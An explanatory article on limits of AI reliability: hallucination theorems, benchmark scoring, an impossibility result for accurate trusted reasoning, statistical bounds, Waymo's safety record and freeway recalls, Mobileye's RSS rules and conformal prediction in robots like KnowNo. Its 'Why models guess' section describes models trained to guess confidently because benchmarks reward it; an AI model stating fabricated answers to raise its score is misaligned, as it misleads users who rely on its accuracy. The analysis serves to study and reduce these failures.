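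The theorem depends heavily on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to language models by grouping the statements that a model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average frequency in the source. This requirement is weak, since a model that produced every possible statement equally often would meet it and still hallucinate almost all the time.

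Models acquire some calibration in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model produces its more probable texts too often or too rarely overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. Training that reaches an optimum should therefore remove this kind of miscalibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after the further training that OpenAI used partly to reduce hallucination.

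### Producing text and recognising it

The 2025 paper reaches the same result by a more general route, which starts from the problem of telling valid text from errors. A classifier receives a text that is equally likely to be a valid one from the source or a randomly chosen error, and it has to say which. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text as valid if its own probability of producing that text is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If there are V valid texts, then

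generation error rate ≥ 2 · (classification error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model and the source produce texts that the classifier accepts.

The proof adds up two kinds of classifier mistake. Suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects a tenth of the valid text from the source. A calibrated model then produces rejected texts about a tenth of the time. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/E each, so together they make up at most V/E of the output, and the other rejected texts must be errors.

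Anything that makes valid text hard to recognise therefore makes it hard to produce. Missing facts are one cause, and an unsuitable model is another. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It processes words in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better reasoning fixed that error, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

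This version of the theorem also allows for questions and the answer "I don't know". Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them answer a birthday question that appears only once, and each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. The correction terms come to about two percentage points, so with 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model will give wrong answers to at least 18% of questions from the same source. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs on barely more than 20%, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

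### Ways around the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly miscalibrated. If every training example gives a date, this model has a δ of 1, and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero.

Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception. Their system looks up a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, in a database. It passes well-formed sums to a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the stored answers and the calculator are right, the system has a worst-case guarantee that it never gives a wrong answer, whatever the input. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Kalai and Vempala had also warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination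 is inevitable.

The list of stored answers is not subject to the bound because it does not generalise. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the valid range. A system that answers from a list misses part of the valid range. It also has to match each question to the right entry, which is easy when the wording is fixed but much harder when people ask in their own words.

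Many useful facts are not arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala give 572 < 120523 as an example of a systematic fact, which a learner can get right by finding the rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such facts. They also see none for titles of articles and books, which usually appear in several places because authors and publishers advertise them. Models invented titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suspected that the models lacked the capacity to store so many. When a model summarises a document, a separate check can compare the summary with the document and discard unsupported claims. An agent filling in a visa form from a passport scan can therefore avoid inventing a date of birth, provided it reads the scan correctly and asks the traveller when the date is illegible.

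### Why models guess

Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but finished models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Searching the web reduces hallucination, but a model that finds nothing useful still scores better on these tests by guessing.

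OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and the older o4-mini only 1%. According to OpenAI, a model that guesses looks better on most scoreboards than a careful one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human ratings can also encourage guessing, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

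Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little effect compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

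Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports a "hallucination rate" defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30, has a rate of 25%. A model that answers 95 correctly and 5 wrongly makes half as many mistakes but has a rate of 100%, because it never declines.

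In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate can change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier set of questions, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while its accuracy rose only modestly.

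A model can have a low rate without declining nearly every question. Carbon's overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. That score and its rate of 11% imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

These differences suggest that how often a leading model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trained it. But a rate of 4% is an average over one set of questions. A guarantee would need, for example, a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, or a proof that a separate program can check.

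### A set of answers designed to defeat every model

In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues gave a non-statistical argument that hallucination is inevitable. They number the language models and the questions, then choose a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's answer, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model on the list fails in the same way. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training can be listed as a separate model.

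The argument works for any list of models that a computer program can generate, but it is a form of reading A, that no learner succeeds on every possible target. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers so that every model on the list fails, and a program that isn't on the list can compute all of those answers. The argument therefore doesn't show that a model must be wrong about chemistry or airline timetables. It also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so the database with a calculator is a fair reply to the broader claim that every model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues accept that some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in practice, such as what a well-encrypted message says, but a model can decline to answer those.

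### The price of never being wrong

A system that may decline can avoid all errors, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that it must then give up something else. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every input, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
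- The system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

No system can have all three properties. The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel, who showed that some true statements in a formal system have no proof within it, and Turing, who showed that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop.

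Let A be an AI system that examines computer programs and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that works like this:

1. G receives a program P and a step-by-step record of A examining P.
2. If the record isn't a genuine run of A, or doesn't end with the answer "always stops", G stops immediately.
3. Otherwise, G runs P on this same input (P together with the record) and returns something different from P's result.

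If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly found to stop. But A can never return that answer about G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and a genuine record of A's answer. G would then have to return something different from what it returns on that input, which is impossible. A also can't return the answer that G does not always stop, because that would be false. It must therefore return "don't know". Yet anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops.

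A more powerful system A′ could handle G, but the same construction then yields a new program that A′ can't handle. The problem also arises when the question is only whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps. A program can ask A whether that same program will stop within T steps, and stop at once if the answer is "no". The correct answer is "no" and has a short proof, but an accurate A can't give it without taking almost T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. An accurate, trusted checker must leave some of these cases undecided even though people who trust it can settle them.

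The humans in this proof have an advantage over A only because they assume that A is accurate. Their conclusion that G stops depends on that assumption and may be wrong if A is inaccurate. A could print the same argument as "if I am accurate, then G stops" without error. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people generally reason better than machines, and they distinguish their result from the philosophers' argument that Gödel's theorem shows human insight can do what no computer can.

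Panigrahy and Sharan also concede that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a single peculiar program is enough to make a system fail it. For an AI travel agent that books flights, the main drawback of accuracy is having to ask a person whenever it isn't sure. The theorem is more relevant to an AI system that checks software which itself calls that system. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that such self-reference may become plausible as systems become more general.

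### Bounds for trained language models

Theorists can also bound the future performance of a language model that someone has already trained. The simplest method extends the PAC argument for a finite hypothesis class H to models that don't fit every example. If the loss, a penalty for poor predictions, is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model's average loss on new data exceeds its average on the n training examples by at most

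√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where δ is now the permitted chance of failure.

A model with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power of 16 billion possible models, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. Its developers would need about 550 billion independent documents to bring the gap down to 0.1. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for language models by training them in a form that compresses well. A model with a short description belongs to a much smaller class, so fewer documents are enough.

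Such a bound guarantees how well the model predicts text on average, if the text comes from the same source as the training data, but not that what the model writes is true. For birthdays it had never seen, the best possible predictor would give every date equal probability. If it wrote text by sampling from those probabilities, it would get about 364 in 365 of those birthdays wrong.

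## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

The simplest way to bound the error rate of a finished model is to run it on fresh cases and count the failures. This requires no hypothesis class and no access to the model's parameters, so it works for any black box, including a driverless car.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If np were more than 3, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after n trials without a failure, the engineer has 95% confidence that

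p ≤ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a model that answers n fresh questions without a mistake has an error rate of at most 3/n on questions from the same source, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 questions, that is 0.3%. The bound rises to 4.7/n after one mistake, 6.3/n after two, 7.8/n after three and 17/n after ten. If the true error rate equaled the bound, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few mistakes.

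Such a test needs only about 460 fresh examples, if the finished rule gets them all right. The PAC bound for linear rules requires 284,000 for the same error rate and confidence. But the test may show that the rule is bad.

The trials also have to be fresh. If developers run 1,000 versions of a model on the same test set and keep one that makes no mistakes, that version may have passed by luck. To allow for this, they must replace the 3 with ln(1,000/0.05), which is about 9.9.

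### Failures too rare to test for

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

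Aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is much harder to test. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible test could show that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would need three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running side by side on realistic inputs. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs doesn't help, since observing failures that rare takes just as long. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several programs written by separate teams and multiplying their failure rates. In experiments, such programs had failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

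This is a quantitative version of reading C, that nobody can know from examples alone that a model makes no errors. The software may be good enough, or even perfect, but testing alone can't show it.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven enough miles to try the method on real data. According to Waymo's published safety record, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in about 180 crashes that injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 3 and about 58, a reduction of 95%. The upper bound on the rate of these more serious crashes, calculated from the three that occurred, is still more than 85% below the human rate.

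Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can repeat it from the published data.

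The comparison group is everyone who drives in those places, including drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also could not match the comparison group by time of day, and its cities get very little snow.

In three cities, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes at all, which the company reports as a 100% reduction in each. The rule of three separates them:

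| City | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over the same distance, so they would have had a 15% chance of having none.

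Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance. Waymo gives no rate for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how closely the simulation matches real driving.

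### The closed lanes

All of these comparisons are for surface streets. Waymo had too few freeway miles to compare, and its cars had problems on freeways in 2026.

In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company took its cars off freeways, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles in June, and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July.

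The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. That same week, another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

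Waymo then paused all its driverless freeway rides in the US, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes, and that its only remedy so far was to keep them off freeways. The vehicles still carry passengers on city streets.

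Waymo says none of the autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury. They would therefore not have counted as failures in its crash statistics, even if those statistics had covered freeways. The safety record and the ban are consistent because they concern different roads and different kinds of failure.

### Same roads, same software, independent trials

The rule of three assumes that future trials come from the same source as past ones. Moving from streets to freeways or opening in a new city is a distribution shift. Waymo's safety record covers five metropolitan areas, fewer than half of those where it operates. Even on familiar roads, some conditions are too rare to account for many of the total miles. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

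The trials must also be independent, but a robotaxi fleet's miles are not. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misses a row of cones, the next may well see it. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. For this kind of failure, the relevant number of trials is closer to the number of different closures than to the number of miles. If a fleet has passed 30 closures without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 10% per closure, however many miles it drove.

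Software updates are harder to deal with because the bound strictly applies to only one version of the software, and each update sets n back to zero. If a version drives 20 million miles without a serious crash before Waymo replaces it, the upper bound on its serious crash rate is 0.15 per million miles, not far below the human rate of 0.21. Every version could be excellent and still be replaced before it reaches 275 million miles.

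Counting the old miles in full after an update assumes that the new version is at least as good as the old one, which the old miles can't show. Discarding them all would be too strict, since most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. Waymo pools miles across versions because splitting them would leave too little data for each, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the mileage.

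Updates can also introduce new faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The first known case was in September 2025, after the fleet had driven more than 56.7 million miles. School buses are common, so the fault may well have been new.

Reimer also points out that remote staff help cars that run into difficulty. The safety record therefore reflects the whole service, and a change in staffing could affect it as much as a change in the software.

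### A rule that needs no miles

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye argued that driving more miles was the wrong way to prove safety. Their target was at most one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of testing, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They proposed a set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that provably ensure safety if certain assumptions hold.

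The best-known rule sets the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time t to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than B. If d is negative, any gap is enough.

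The formula describes the worst case. The driver in front brakes as hard as possible and stops after u²/(2B). The car behind speeds up for the whole response time, covering vt + ½at², and then brakes as gently as the rule allows, which takes another (v + at)²/(2b). If the initial gap is larger than the difference between the total distances the two cars travel, they can't collide.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8. The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car behind must respond within half a second by braking at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. A car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule never runs into the car ahead.

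This is a worst-case guarantee, since it covers everything the driver in front might do within the stated limits. It also survives changes to a learned planner, provided that a separate component, known as a shield, enforces the rule. But it requires all of the following:

- **The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s².** If it hits a wall and stops almost instantly, the safe distance is about 135 metres.
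- **The car behind can brake at 4 m/s².** On a wet road that allows only 3, it would need 119 metres. With a gap of 79 metres, it could hit the stopped car at about 35 miles per hour.
- **It responds in time.** Half a second has to cover sensing, computing and applying the brakes, and the car must not accelerate at more than 2 m/s² in the meantime.
- **Nobody cuts into the gap.** RSS would hold the driver who cut in responsible, but that wouldn't prevent the crash.
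- **Its perception is correct.** The car has to detect the vehicle in front and measure the gap and both speeds accurately enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues claim only that an RSS car will never cause a crash. Another driver can still run into it from behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the count includes any in which the other driver was at fault.

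The distance rule also doesn't cover closed lanes. A car could keep the required distance from a construction truck and still follow it past the cones. To prevent that, engineers would have to add a rule about closures, and the car would have to recognise the cones.

Perception has no such formula, so the evidence for it is again statistical. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues proposed combining sensing systems that work in different ways, such as cameras and radar. If each of two systems fails at most once in 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Confirming each system's failure rate would take only about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But this relies on the kind of independence that Butler and Finelli had rejected for software. Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a radar signal at the same time, and directly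 testing how often both fail together would again take billions of hours.

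## A robot that asks for help when unsure

A household robot can often wait for an answer, whereas a driverless car has to respond within a fraction of a second. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it can ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that plans with a language model and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The user picks a success rate, such as 85%, and the system is guaranteed to reach it however bad the language model is.

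At each step, KnowNo works like this:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible actions, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

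If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong action only when the program has dropped the right one from the set of candidates. The probability that the set contains the right action is called its coverage, so the program needs a threshold that gives the desired coverage. That threshold can't be taken directly from the model's own probabilities, because language models are often confident and wrong.

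### Finding the threshold

Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed conformal prediction, and KnowNo uses a simple version called split conformal prediction. Let α be the permitted rate of misses.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits. KnowNo's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. Collect n scenarios with known correct answers, known as the calibration set, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
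3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, it is the 90th.
4. In a new scenario, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.8. The program then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.62 and the metal bowl 0.31, the program keeps both and the robot asks for help. If the model gives them 0.93 and 0.04, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

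The proof of coverage needs only exchangeability, which means that the score of the new scenario's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The chance of that is 90%, and ties can only raise it. For any n and α, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. The proof holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives correct answers high scores, which raises the threshold, so the program keeps more options.

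This 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new scenarios. An engineer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be above or below 90%. Across repeated i.i.d. sets of 99 examples, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10 if the scores have no ties. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 points, so nine sets in ten give coverage between roughly 85% and 94%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

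Ren and colleagues corrected for this by calibrating to a stricter level than the target. They used 400 examples and wanted 99% confidence that their particular set was good enough. For a target of 85%, that meant calibrating for about 89%.

### What KnowNo achieved in 2023

The experiments used PaLM-2L, a Google language model. In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. KnowNo's success rate was closer overall to the 85% target than those of the other methods, one of which asked the model whether it was certain. Another method, Simple Set, built a set of options by starting with the most probable and adding more until the model's stated probabilities reached a chosen total. When the instructions were vague about position, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate.

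Ren and colleagues then ran tests on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew, with a target of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things and threw them away, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned Simple Set to get as many plans right as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
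| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot could not always carry out the right plan. The guarantee assumes that it can, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the person gives the right answer.

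The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still got 87% of the plans right, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. A model that chose letters at random would have the same guarantee, but the robot would ask almost every time. The guarantee applies to the robot and its helper together, and in the sorting task the helper had to help at least once in nearly every trial.

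Later work reduced the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to avoid leaving unnecessary options in its sets. They tested it in a simulated grid world with missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, with a target of 95%. Before any training for the task, the model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and their method reduced it to 9.7%. Even so, the robot completed only about half of its missions without asking for help.

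### What the average hides

Suppose a robot's sets contain the right action 98% of the time for nine tenths of its instructions, and 18% of the time for the rest. Its overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, as promised. If the remaining tenth are the instructions that involve the stove, where the owner most needs the guarantee, the sets will still omit the right action 82% of the time.

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, but not conditional coverage, which would hold for each input separately. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible source of data without making its prediction sets uselessly large.

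The reason is the same as in Young's example of the hidden bit. If no exact situation occurs twice, the calibration set does not contain today's situation, and it would be the same whichever of KnowNo's five options were right today. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in this particular situation, whichever option is right, must therefore keep each of the five with a probability of at least 90%, so it would keep at least 4.5 options on average.

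Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that a weaker requirement is also too demanding. The requirement is 90% coverage on every group that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs, without anyone naming the groups. A crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99%. Misses then make up 1% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they are at most a tenth of it. Without further assumptions, no method can do much better.

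Engineers can also calibrate separately for groups they name in advance. For example, they can give stove instructions their own calibration set and threshold, and if the instructions within the group are exchangeable, the proof gives 90% coverage for that group. Groups can also depend on the right answer, and *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a version that calibrates each class of answer separately. Each group needs enough examples. At α = 0.1, a group with eight examples has no threshold, because the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, so the program must keep every option. With nine examples, the threshold is the worst score in the group, and actual coverage varies with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

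### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails if the robot moves to a different kind of home. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to language models that debate exam questions, and its example of such a failure is calibrating on one year's exam and testing on another's. Statisticians have found substitutes for exchangeability, each with its own conditions.

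Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed reweighting in 2019. If microwave instructions are three times as common in the new home as in the calibration set, each microwave example counts three times when the program looks for the threshold. In general, an example with input x gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration).

This method replaces exchangeability with the assumptions that the engineer knows these ratios and that only the mix of inputs has changed, so each possible answer to a given input is as likely to be right as before. It doesn't work for inputs that never occurred in calibration, because their ratio is infinite.

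Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès dropped assumptions about the data altogether in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the working miss rate after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. The working rate αₜ drops after a miss, which makes the next sets larger, and rises slightly after a hit. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the program keeps everything and can't miss, so αₜ rises at the next step. If αₜ reaches 1, the program keeps nothing and must miss, so αₜ drops. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

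Adding up the updates over T predictions shows that the share of misses differs from α by |αₜ₊₁ − α₁|/(γT), where t = T. If the method starts at α₁ = α = 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.91/(0.01 × T). After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary chose every input.

But this guarantee applies over the long run. Starting from 0.1, the robot could make about a dozen mistakes in a row before the method forced it to keep every option. The method also needs feedback after each prediction on whether the set included the true answer. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that a deployed agent can't observe this, because the true answers aren't available at the time. It can observe only how often it had to ask, which doesn't measure how often the set missed.

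Conformal risk control (Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to other kinds of loss. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), it can limit the average of a loss such as the share of correct labels missing from a list. It still requires exchangeability, now of the losses, and also requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss in any single case. For losses between 0 and 1, with n = 99 and α = 0.1, the method picks the least cautious setting at which the 99 calibration losses total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this gives the 90th score again.

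The extra condition often fails for actions. A robot can add options to a list, but no setting makes a particular action less harmful. Prinster and colleagues therefore control the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. They start from a policy known to be safe and limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action. The program can compute each action's probability under both policies, so it can reweight the safe policy's data without estimating the ratios of those probabilities. The method also requires stable calibration, meaning that replacing one example changes the result little, and it assumes that the environment itself doesn't change.

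### Calibrating whole tasks

An agent's actions change what it sees next. A robot that puts the wrong bowl in the microwave faces a different scene from one that chose correctly, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) list conformal guarantees for agents among the field's open problems. They explain that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for a whole run, because each step depends on the earlier ones and its correctness may depend on how the task ends.

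Their own measurements show how much an agent's calibration can change within a run. They recorded 300 runs of an agent answering questions that require facts from several documents. At step 1, the agent estimated its chance of success at 49% on average but succeeded in 66% of runs. In the 15 runs that reached step 6, it estimated 45% and succeeded in 13%. Recalibrating on all steps together raised the overconfidence at step 6 from 32 to 41 percentage points, because most of the data came from early steps.

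KnowNo avoids the problem by treating a whole task as one example. For each calibration task, a person labels the right action at every step, and the program records only the worst score. The program sets a threshold from these worst scores and applies it at every step of a new task. The new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks even though its steps are not exchangeable with one another. With a target of 90%, its worst step therefore has at least a 90% chance of passing the threshold, and if that step passes, so do all the others.

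The calibration tasks contain only scenes that the robot would see if it had acted correctly so far. A new task matches them as long as every set has contained the right action, because the robot then either takes that action or gets it from the person. Once a set leaves out the right action, the task counts as a failure whatever the robot sees next. The proof therefore needs the person's help, and it does not carry over to an agent that runs on its own and has to recover from its mistakes.

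*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts what each would do. One language model describes the predictions in words, and another picks those that match the instruction or "none of the above". If it picks only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm.

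Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 sequences with a target of 85%. When the robot had to put a cup in the right bin, a person helped at 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when the person watched and chose when to step in. Two further learned models describe what the movements would do, and the guarantee now depends on those descriptions being accurate.

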